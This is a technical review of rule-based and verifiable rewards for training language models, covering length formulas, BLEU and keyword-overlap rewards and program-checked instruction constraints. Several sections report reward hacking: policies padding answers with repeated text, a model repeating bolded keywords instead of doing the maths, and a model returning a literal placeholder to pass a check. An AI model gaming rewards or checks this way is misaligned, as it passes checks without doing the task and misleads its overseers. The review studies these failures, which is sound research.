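| The same 100 words three times | 3.0 | 0.34 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| The 100 words plus 200 off the subject | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 300 words on the subject | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |

LI multiplied by RP is roughly the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by 100, because the word count nearly cancels. Repeating text therefore adds almost nothing to the reward, but any new text increases it. Multiplying by relevance only partly discourages padding, since tripling the length with new text still raises the reward unless relevance falls below a third of its original value.

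Kim and Seo trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on questions from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two answers. They added the measurements one at a time and ran PPO for up to 5,000 steps with each version of the formula. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions with both the formula used in training and StarlingRM-34B, a strong reward model that served as the gold standard. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two scores rank the checkpoints in the same order. They repeated the experiment with a different starting model and a second set of instructions, AlpacaFarm.

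| Reward | Rank correlation, Anthropic-HH | Rank correlation, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full formula with the switch | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Each rank correlation is based on only about ten checkpoints and does not measure how much the gold score rose. Despite these limitations, the difference between length alone and the full formula is large enough to be credible, and it appeared with both datasets. The difference between 0.86 and 0.99 is less certain. Relevance alone also failed to raise the gold score.

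### Why the two length experiments disagree

Rewarding length alone worked for Singhal and colleagues but failed in Kim and Seo's later experiment, where the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell while the length reward kept rising, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Singhal and colleagues had trained for 150 to 200 steps in most runs and never for more than 400. Kim and Seo presume that those runs ended before the decline began.

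This is plausible but untested, and the step counts are not directly comparable. Each step covered 64 answers in the earlier study and apparently between 8 and 32 in the later one, so 400 steps in the earlier study may have used as much data as the first 1,000 in the later one.

The result could also come from a difference between the two rewards rather than from training time. The earlier formula peaks at a target length and then declines, whereas Kim and Seo's reward increases with every additional word. Their length-trained policy averaged 351 tokens on AlpacaEval, up from 126, and about a third of its four-word sequences were repeats. A reward that peaks at 156 tokens would not have encouraged such answers. Training with the earlier reward for 5,000 steps would settle which explanation is right, but neither team did so.

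### What happened to other abilities

To check whether training had harmed performance on other tasks, Kim and Seo tested the AlpacaFarm policies on 119 tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions, and scored the answers by ROUGE-L. They also had GPT-4 judge what share of the sentences in each AlpacaEval answer were relevant to the question. UltraRM-13B and StarlingRM-34B in the table are learned reward models.

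| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Relevant sentences | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × repetition | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Full formula | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |
| Full formula, question types assigned at random | 34.8% | 82.6% | 28.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 85.1% | 28.8 |
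| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0% | 87.3% | 17.3 |

Training on length alone raised the AlpacaEval score by less than one point and cut the score on SuperNI, which tests whether a model can follow precise instructions, by almost four-fifths. Training on StarlingRM-34B, which rewards overall quality, gave the best win rate but halved the SuperNI score. Only the full formula preserved the model's ability to follow precise instructions.

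The SuperNI column is less dramatic than it looks, for two reasons. First, ROUGE-L penalizes correct but wordy answers, so some of the drop may reflect verbosity rather than lost skill. Second, the full formula partly rewards what SuperNI measures, because SuperNI tasks call for constrained answers that match a reference, and the closed-question rule rewards something very similar. The run with random question types supports this second explanation, since the score fell to 28.4 when the rule no longer applied to the right questions.

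### Does the formula replace preference data?

On Anthropic-HH, the full formula raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 15.9% to 23.4%, while StarlingRM-34B reached 29.1% and UltraRM-13B reached 28.0%. The formula achieved a little over half of the best reward model's gain. It compared better with StarlingRM-34B on two smaller benchmarks that also use GPT-4 as the judge, scoring 76.9 against 79.4 on Vicuna-Bench and 4.4 against 4.3 on MT-Bench. It also beat two weaker reward models trained largely on people's choices, which reached 19.6% and 19.1% on AlpacaEval.

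These win rates are not corrected for length, and the formula's policy wrote the longest answers of the three, at 243 tokens compared with 220 and 213. How much this matters depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured judges' preference for longer answers using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On its scale, where zero is neutral, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. Kim and Seo's results suggest that their judge had some length bias, because the policy trained on length alone won 67.5% of its Vicuna-Bench comparisons with the supervised model despite its repetition.

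The formula is much weaker at picking the better of two existing answers. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, chance is 50%:

| Reward | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 77.7% | 32.0% | 41.5% | 57.7% |
| Full formula | 80.2% | 46.3% | 62.3% | 57.0% |
| UltraRM-13B | 97.2% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| StarlingRM-34B | 97.5% | 55.7% | 86.5% | 90.6% |

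The formula did no better than length on reasoning pairs, which is unsurprising because it measures subject matter and doesn't check reasoning steps. It did much better than length on safety pairs and slightly better than UltraRM-13B, but was 24 points behind StarlingRM-34B. These results support Kim and Seo's decision to limit their claim to general helpfulness. However, accuracy on RewardBench's fixed pairs was a poor guide to the result of training, since UltraRM-13B had higher overall accuracy than the formula but produced a worse policy on AlpacaFarm, by both win rate and SuperNI score.

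Kim and Seo present the formula as a baseline that needs no pairwise human feedback. The reward calculation uses none, but preferences entered the experiment elsewhere. The starting model for Anthropic-HH had been trained to imitate 161,000 answers that people had chosen over alternatives. The researchers also added parts to the formula until its score rose together with StarlingRM-34B's, so a preference reward model guided the design. StarlingRM-34B had been trained on comparisons made by AI models. The researchers did not have people evaluate whether the final policies were more helpful.

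GPT-4 sorted the questions into open and closed, and the researchers agreed with its labels on about 83% of a sample of 100. The boundary is often unclear. For example, GPT-4 classed a question about deodorising clothes without washing them as open and one about healing cuticles as closed. The closed-question rule also needs a reference text written for every question.

The experiment supports the claim that, once a model has learned from good answers, a few simple measurements can supply much of the further gain in model judges' scores on ordinary chat. It does not show that these measurements can replace human preference data. The comparison with the weaker reward models also reflects their weaknesses as much as the formula's strengths.

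### Correcting length in learned rewards

Reward models have improved since these experiments, but length bias persists. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores had a 0.53 correlation with length, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. The best correction tested lowered the correlation only to 0.47.

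Policies still exploit the length bias. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO on a learned reward doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. The improvement evidently didn't require the extra thousand tokens, and since the average length barely changed, a judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain the gain.

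Many corrections for length bias estimate how much of a reward model's score comes from length and subtract it. Early versions assumed a linear relationship between length and score. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train a small network to learn the shape of that relationship. Other methods listed in *CoLD* (2025) use local averages or a separate model of the length effect.

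Training a reward model not to favor long answers can make it favor short ones instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually picked the correct one once it was padded, which reflects the familiar bias toward length. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that bias, often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates padded from concise answers and removing it.

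Even a correction that shortens answers as intended may do harm elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on

learned reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

which charges for length much as Kim and Seo's formula pays for it. They ran four training runs at each of three values of λ. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the average confidence it stated rose from 0.80 to 0.84. With λ at 0, both stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

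Their explanation is that reward models score confident answers higher and that expressing doubt takes words, so a penalty on length pushes the policy towards sounding certain. This fits the rise in confidence well. Accuracy may also have fallen simply because a shorter answer leaves less room to work towards the right one. Either way, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have counted the penalty as a success.

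Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. As with ROUGE, training depends on how answers to the same prompt are ranked. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None measured enough other properties of the resulting policies to establish that the correction had removed a bias rather than moved it, and none checked whether the policies had become more confident.

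## Word overlap as the reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) again used word overlap as a reward, this time for following general instructions. They used BLEU, the machine translation score that had done poorly on summaries, and reported that it trained models about as well as a reward model did. This is probably the strongest published case for replacing a preference reward with a narrow automatic one, because they tested the metric's agreement with people, trained policies on it, had people compare the results and measured some unrewarded properties.

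### How BLEU scores an answer

For each length n from 1 to 4, BLEU finds the precision p_n, the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference text. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word earns nothing. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP · exp( ¼ · (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) )

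BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

where c is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. If there are several references, a match with any of them counts, and r comes from the one closest in length.

Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes of traffic today" (12 words). Ignoring capitals, three possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
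|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 and has eight lanes | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| The bridge opened in 1923 and has eight lanes | 7/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Traffic has used its eight lanes since 1932 | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.61 | 0 |

Getting the year wrong costs almost half the score, because the year belongs to several of the longer sequences. BLEU can therefore pick up some factual errors without any knowledge of facts. But the third answer is a fair paraphrase and scores zero. (Chang and colleagues smoothed the counts, which lifts such scores slightly above zero.)

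### Agreement with people's choices

Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask two unnamed models a question and choose the better answer. Chang and colleagues sampled 889 pairs of answers from this data, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. The data had no reference texts, so they had other language models write some.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
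| Picking the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27B | 77.6% |

In their final version, from October 2025, Chang and colleagues still give 75.6% for the larger reward model in the introduction but 77.6% where they report the test. The difference matters little, because with 889 pairs each figure has a margin of error of about three points. BLEU with good references was therefore either level with the reward models or slightly behind them, and clearly ahead of length. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests that the two measure different things.

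These rates are much higher than the 57% or 58% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE on summaries from supervised models. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU on the Chatbot Arena pairs, so the switch from ROUGE to BLEU can't explain the gap. The difference in pairs probably matters more. In Stiennon's test the same model wrote both summaries, whereas Chatbot Arena compares answers from two different models, one of which is often much stronger. An answer that resembles a strong model's answer may simply come from the stronger of the two. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well BLEU ranks several answers from one policy, which a reward has to do in training.

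Agreement also varied by subject. In a larger test on 18,219 pairs, with references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Two correct solutions can share very few word sequences, and the program that splits text into words for BLEU also handles equations badly.

### Training on BLEU

For the training test, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 English prompts, most of them writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public collection that supplies a reference answer for each. They ran each starting model on all of them and kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Then they trained each model with GRPO for one pass, sampling eight answers per prompt, with either BLEU or the 8B reward model as the reward. For comparison, they also trained models on random rewards and by supervised fine-tuning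 on the reference answers.

The scores below are averages over four benchmarks (MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench), all with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
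| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own instruct version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU as the reward produced a gain of 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. The gap was wider on the smaller Qwen model, where BLEU gained 3.7 points and the reward model 6.1. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but one pass of plain supervised training beat both. Random rewards are an important control because they can improve some Qwen models at mathematics. They did nothing useful here, so the gains from BLEU must come from what BLEU measures.

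The supervised runs raise a stronger objection to using BLEU as a reward. One pass of supervised training takes far fewer steps than one pass of GRPO, so Chang and colleagues also ran supervised training for the same 1,250 steps. It then beat BLEU on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points, and matched it on Llama. They point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. But anyone with the references BLEU needs can also train on them directly, and in these results that worked at least as well.

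Choosing hard prompts mattered more than choosing between BLEU and the reward model. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 when trained with BLEU on the hardest prompts, 40.7 when trained on a random selection and 33.4 when trained on the easiest, slightly below its score before training. Training with the reward model on the same hardest prompts gave 44.1. This reversed the order of the two rewards, so a gap of about one point between them means little.

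The starting models help explain why hard prompts worked so well. Apart from some initial supervised training for Llama, they had learned only to continue text, and they often failed to answer at all. Asked for headlines about bio-energy, Qwen2.5-7B produced an unrelated programming exercise with some Korean mixed in. Prompts with very low BLEU scores were often ones where the model failed in a similar way. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer like an assistant, which any decent example answer can teach. The instruct versions, which had much more training, stayed well ahead, and the experiment does not show whether BLEU could improve a model that already answers well.

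*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports an independent test of the released BLEU-trained models on chat and creative writing. The paper's own Llama model, trained with a reward model, scored about 13 points higher on average than the BLEU-trained Llama. The training set-ups also differed in other ways, so the reward may account for only part of this gap.

### Accuracy, length and verbal habits

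Chang and colleagues checked the facts in the Qwen2.5-7B policies' answers with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and looks for support in web search results. VeriScore's main score combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Question set | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
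| FreshQA, combined score | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact, combined score | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians, combined score | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| FreshQA, precision | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| LongFact, precision | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| AskHistorians, precision | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

The BLEU policy had the highest precision on all three sets. This fits the idea that a wrong name or number breaks up matching sequences, as the wrong year did for the bridge. Its leads over supervised training on LongFact and AskHistorians are only one to two points, with 100 questions per set, so they could be due to chance. VeriScore also makes mistakes. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three policies named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and gave three different wrong birthdays. VeriScore rejected the BLEU policy's claim that she was still alive in October 2023 but accepted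 its claim that she was the oldest living person.

The BLEU policy's answers averaged 686 tokens across the benchmarks, compared with 554 for the reward-model policy, so a judge that favours length could have helped it. But on Llama, the BLEU policy wrote shorter answers (578 tokens against 764) and still scored slightly higher. On WildBench's creative tasks, where having only one reference per prompt was a natural worry, the BLEU version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 and the reward-model version 67.2.

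After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!". Fewer than 1% of the references begin with that word, so BLEU's reward for matching them doesn't explain the habit. When trained with the reward model instead, the same starting model began 71% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency left over from Qwen's original training.

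### The comparison by people

For 120 prompts, two annotators compared the answers of the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They did not know which version had written each answer, and the researchers had removed openings that could identify it. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, though neither had helped to set up the task or seen any outputs before. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people find the two versions equally good.

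"At least as good" counts every tie in BLEU's favour, so two evenly matched policies would both score above 50%, and more ties would raise both scores. The published figures also allow a count of outright wins. The two annotators made 240 judgements in total and clearly preferred the reward-model answer in 96 of them (39 and 57). Both expressed a clear preference on only 63 of the 120 prompts, so at least one of them called a tie on each of the other 57. That leaves at most 87 outright wins for BLEU.

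The reward-model policy therefore won more often, though a lead of 96 to 87 would be well within chance. BLEU's true number of wins could also be lower than 87. The annotators' agreement on those 63 prompts was only fair (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This evidence is enough to rule out the kind of collapse people saw in summaries trained on ROUGE, but far too little to show that the two policies are equally good.

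### Why overlap worked this time

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better reference texts and better training algorithms. The first is plausible because the summariser of Paulus and colleagues had learned to write from one collection of news articles, while a modern model has learned from vastly more text. Nearly all the answers a modern model samples are readable, so the reward is needed only to select among them. The differences between starting models also fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, which Chang and colleagues believe had seen little or no instruction data in its original training, gained 3.1 points from training with BLEU as the reward, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.3.

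The references had also improved. Labellers had rated the old news highlights below the articles' own opening sentences, whereas the Tulu 3 answers are attempts to help the person asking. The choice of overlap score seems to matter less. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, reached 44.2 as a reward on the 1,000 hardest prompts, and an average of BLEU and ROUGE-L reached 41.6.

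Training may have stopped too early to reveal any harm from the BLEU reward. It lasted 1,250 steps of 32 answers each, and Kim and Seo's length reward also improved answers for its first 1,000 to 1,500 steps before it began to harm them. BLEU is harder to exploit than length because padding lowers its precision, so it may well keep improving answers for longer. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore longer training, and it is unknown how far a model can be optimised for BLEU before its answers get worse.

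### Preferences inside the reference texts

BLEU compares an answer with a reference that someone considered good, so the reward still depends on human judgement. People wrote 45% of the answers in the 50,000-prompt pool. Most of the rest came from ChatGPT and similar models, whose developers had trained them on human preferences. A policy that learns to resemble these models' answers indirectly learns those preferences, including ones about tone, layout and refusals. Using BLEU does remove the need to collect new comparisons and train a reward model on them.

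Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts, using references written by different models, to see how much the source of the references matters.

| References by | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and models) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

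With Gemini's references, the policy finished at 34.3, almost exactly where it had started. Gemini was one of the strongest models on the list, but its answers averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write no more than 512, so the brevity penalty applied to almost everything the policy wrote. Long references had also weakened BLEU in the agreement test. Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the size of this mismatch correlated with agreement at −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that in long texts the unmatched sequences outweigh the informative ones.

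The Gemini run also shows that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee good training results. Word overlap with its references matched the user's choice 69.5% of the time, only a few points below Claude's rate, yet the references were useless for training. Across the five reference models, agreement and training results had a correlation of 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with five data points it is hardly evidence of any relationship.

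### Scoring content and style separately

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, kept the reference text but replaced BLEU with a more selective comparison, which they call RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer to the prompt should address. For each key point it then picks out keywords from the reference, such as names, dates and short phrases. These make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's answer and compares their order with that in the reference:

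score for a key point = longest sequence of keywords in the same order in both texts / number of keywords in whichever text has more

Repeated keywords count each time. Suppose that the reference for the bridge mentions "1932", "steel" and "eight lanes", in that order:

| Keywords found in the answer | Longest shared sequence | Larger count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932, steel, eight lanes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
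| steel, 1932, eight lanes | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1932, steel, eight lanes, three times over | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |

The content reward takes the best match among three references for each key point, then averages these matches over all key points. For style, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six short Python functions that check whether an answer resembles the reference in features such as length, number of paragraphs and use of headings. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

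Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts with GRPO. Their reward model, an 8B Skywork model, was at the top of RewardBench in September 2025. The scores here are averages over five benchmarks of chat and instruction following:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
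| Supervised, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points. For the two Qwen models, most of this lead came from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether an answer obeys stated constraints, including ones on format. RLVRR led by 3.6 to 5.6 points on these tests, but by only 0.8 to 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare the overall quality of answers. Rewarding style with small programs probably teaches much of what the constraint tests measure. On Llama, though, the largest lead was 4.2 points, on AlpacaEval after correction for length.

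BLEU did much worse here than in the original experiments, trailing the reward model by about five points with all three models. Jiang and colleagues argue that BLEU misses the content people care about. Their random sampling of prompts may also explain the result, since Chang and colleagues had found that training with BLEU gave results 4.6 points lower when prompts were chosen at random than when hard ones were chosen. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more worrying for BLEU, because that model already answered well and training it to match GPT-4o-mini's wording made it worse.

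How the content score is calculated matters a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with the percentage of keywords that appear in the answer, Qwen2.5-3B's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as with no content reward at all (18.1). The policy had learned to write extremely long answers to include as many keywords as possible. Under the full reward, answers grew at first, then shortened and settled, whereas under the reward model they kept getting longer. The choice of keywords mattered less, as the average was still 27.0 when random words from the reference replaced the ones GPT-4o-mini had picked.

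Training with RLVRR did no visible harm to Qwen2.5-3B's knowledge. The model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose from 66.8 to 67.9 with RLVRR and to 67.2 with BLEU, the other overlap reward, but fell to 60.4 after supervised training on 100,000 examples. RLVRR also combined well with answer checking. When half the training prompts were mathematics problems graded by a checker and half were open-ended prompts rewarded with RLVRR, the model scored 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks. Training on mathematics alone gave no higher a mathematics score, and only 22.6 on the open-ended benchmarks.

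The savings come mostly from data. Running GPT-4o-mini on the 10,000 prompts cost about $21, including the extra references. Computing the RLVRR reward takes almost no time, but even a reward model adds only about 8% to the time of each training step, because generating the answers takes much longer than scoring them.

Like BLEU, RLVRR depends on the model that supplies the references, but in RLVRR that model also selects which words count toward the reward and writes the style checks. When Jiang and colleagues used Llama3-70B-Instruct for all three tasks, Qwen2.5-3B's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, about the same as the 28.8 it had reached with the reward model.

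## Program-checked instructions as the reward

Jiang and colleagues used small programs to check whether an answer resembled a reference text in style. Some prompts state conditions, which researchers call constraints, that a program can check without a reference text, for example "use fewer than 100 words" or "answer in three paragraphs". A constraint reward is a verifiable reward that measures one property almost exactly, but the main thing it doesn't measure is whether the answer is useful.

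### How the checks work

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard set of checks in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, including word and paragraph counts, required and forbidden words, capital letters only, and no commas. Most are templates with blanks, such as "answer with at least N words", so one type can yield many constraints. The researchers wrote 541 prompts by taking basic requests and attaching one to three random constraints to each. They used a language model to find illogical prompts and to rephrase the rest, then checked and edited each prompt by hand.

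Even simple checks can give wrong results. If the instruction is to end an email with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text match fails. IFEval therefore reports both a strict score and a loose one. The loose check also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts by the strict check and 79.3% by the loose one. But the loose check sometimes passes an answer that should fail, such as one that meets the word limit only after a line is removed.

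### Constraint rewards in Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used these checks as a reward and introduced the name RLVR. It describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The 8B model was trained first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on about 271,000 pairs of answers, where GPT-4o's ratings determined which answer was preferred. It was then trained with PPO and a KL penalty on 29,946 prompts, half of them requests with constraints and half mathematics problems. An answer earned 10 points if the program confirmed it and 0 otherwise.

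This last stage raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4 and its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 34.5%. Its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The IFEval gain was small partly because the preference data already included about 96,000 pairs aimed at following constraints, and partly because Lambert and colleagues chose to stop early. Some runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but did worse on other benchmarks, and weaker KL penalties usually lowered the average across all benchmarks. The constraint reward was therefore a small supplement to preference data.

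*VerIF* (2025) reports that two models' success on IFEval was more than 20% higher with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. This left room for larger gains, because the models could already produce answers that met the constraints, and reinforcement learning can make such answers more frequent.

### Seen and unseen constraints

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They wrote 58 new ones for a benchmark called IFBench. These range from plausible requests, such as a list with an unusual separator, to constraints closer to puzzles, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Most of the 300 prompts combine a new constraint with an unpublished request from a real user's conversation,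 and people checked that the two were compatible. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

For training, the researchers wrote another 29 constraints that do not appear in IFBench and added the 25 from IFEval. They attached up to five or six of these to each request from Tülu 3's supervised data, using a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. The reward is a weighted sum of the checks:

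V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets constraint i and 0 if it does not. They trained with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt. These are the results for the Tülu 3 8B model, starting from the version after DPO:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraint types seen in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (unseen types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
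| IFBench, constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The skill carried over to unseen constraints, but the model performed far worse on them than on the trained types. More varied training improved results. Training on prompts with five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three. Scores consistently fell when the model was trained on one range of numbers (20 to 40 sentences) and tested on another (1 to 20), so the policy had partly learned particular numbers.

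Pyatkin and colleagues also used the same checks to build preference pairs, in which the preferred answer met every constraint and the rejected one missed at least one. DPO on these pairs scored 79.7 on IFEval, and GRPO on the same prompts scored 89.7. On IFBench, the scores were much closer, at 29.3 and 30.6. In this comparison, GRPO's advantage over DPO was mostly limited to the constraint types used in training.

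One run comes close to testing outright replacement. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on constraints with no supervised or preference stage first. It scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, beating the Tülu model on unseen constraints, but it won only 1.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons and solved 15.3% of the GSM8K problems. This shows that a model can become very good at following constraints while remaining a poor assistant. The missing supervised stage probably explains some of the low scores, so the run doesn't isolate the value of preference data.

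### What happened to the rest of the answer

The Tülu model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval win rate after constraint training, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. They also had GPT-4.1 grade how well each answer served the request with the constraint removed. On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, the model's answers got higher grades before constraint training than after.

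In one case, the prompt was a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and it also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and several other keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did no mathematics.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, describe a shorter version of the same trick. Asked for a blog post title in double angle brackets, a model can return the literal text "<<title>>" and pass the check. To measure this behaviour, they wrote trap instructions that invite shortcuts and kept them out of training. When they gave the reward only if a model judge also found that the answer served the purpose of the request, the share of traps in which the trained model took the shortcut fell from 14.5% to 7.6%.

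### Bringing back a preference reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried a remedy that uses a preference reward S alongside the constraint reward V. It comes from Tülu 3's reward model, which had learned from GPT-4o's choices. The final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. This example instruction helps show what the formula does: "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? Use fewer than 60 words, include the word 'salt' and answer in two paragraphs."

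A useless answer could consist of the paragraph "Wine, shirt, salt." followed by the paragraph "Salt, shirt, wine." It passes all three checks. A helpful answer might read, in a single paragraph: "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, without rubbing. Cover it with salt and leave it for ten minutes. Then rinse the shirt in cold water and wash it as usual. Check that the stain has gone before using a dryer, because heat can set it." It has 46 words and mentions salt, but fails the paragraph check. With each check worth one point and invented preference scores, the rewards are:

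| Reward | Useless answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| All checks or nothing, as in Tülu 3 | 10 | 0 |
| One point per check | 3 | 2 |
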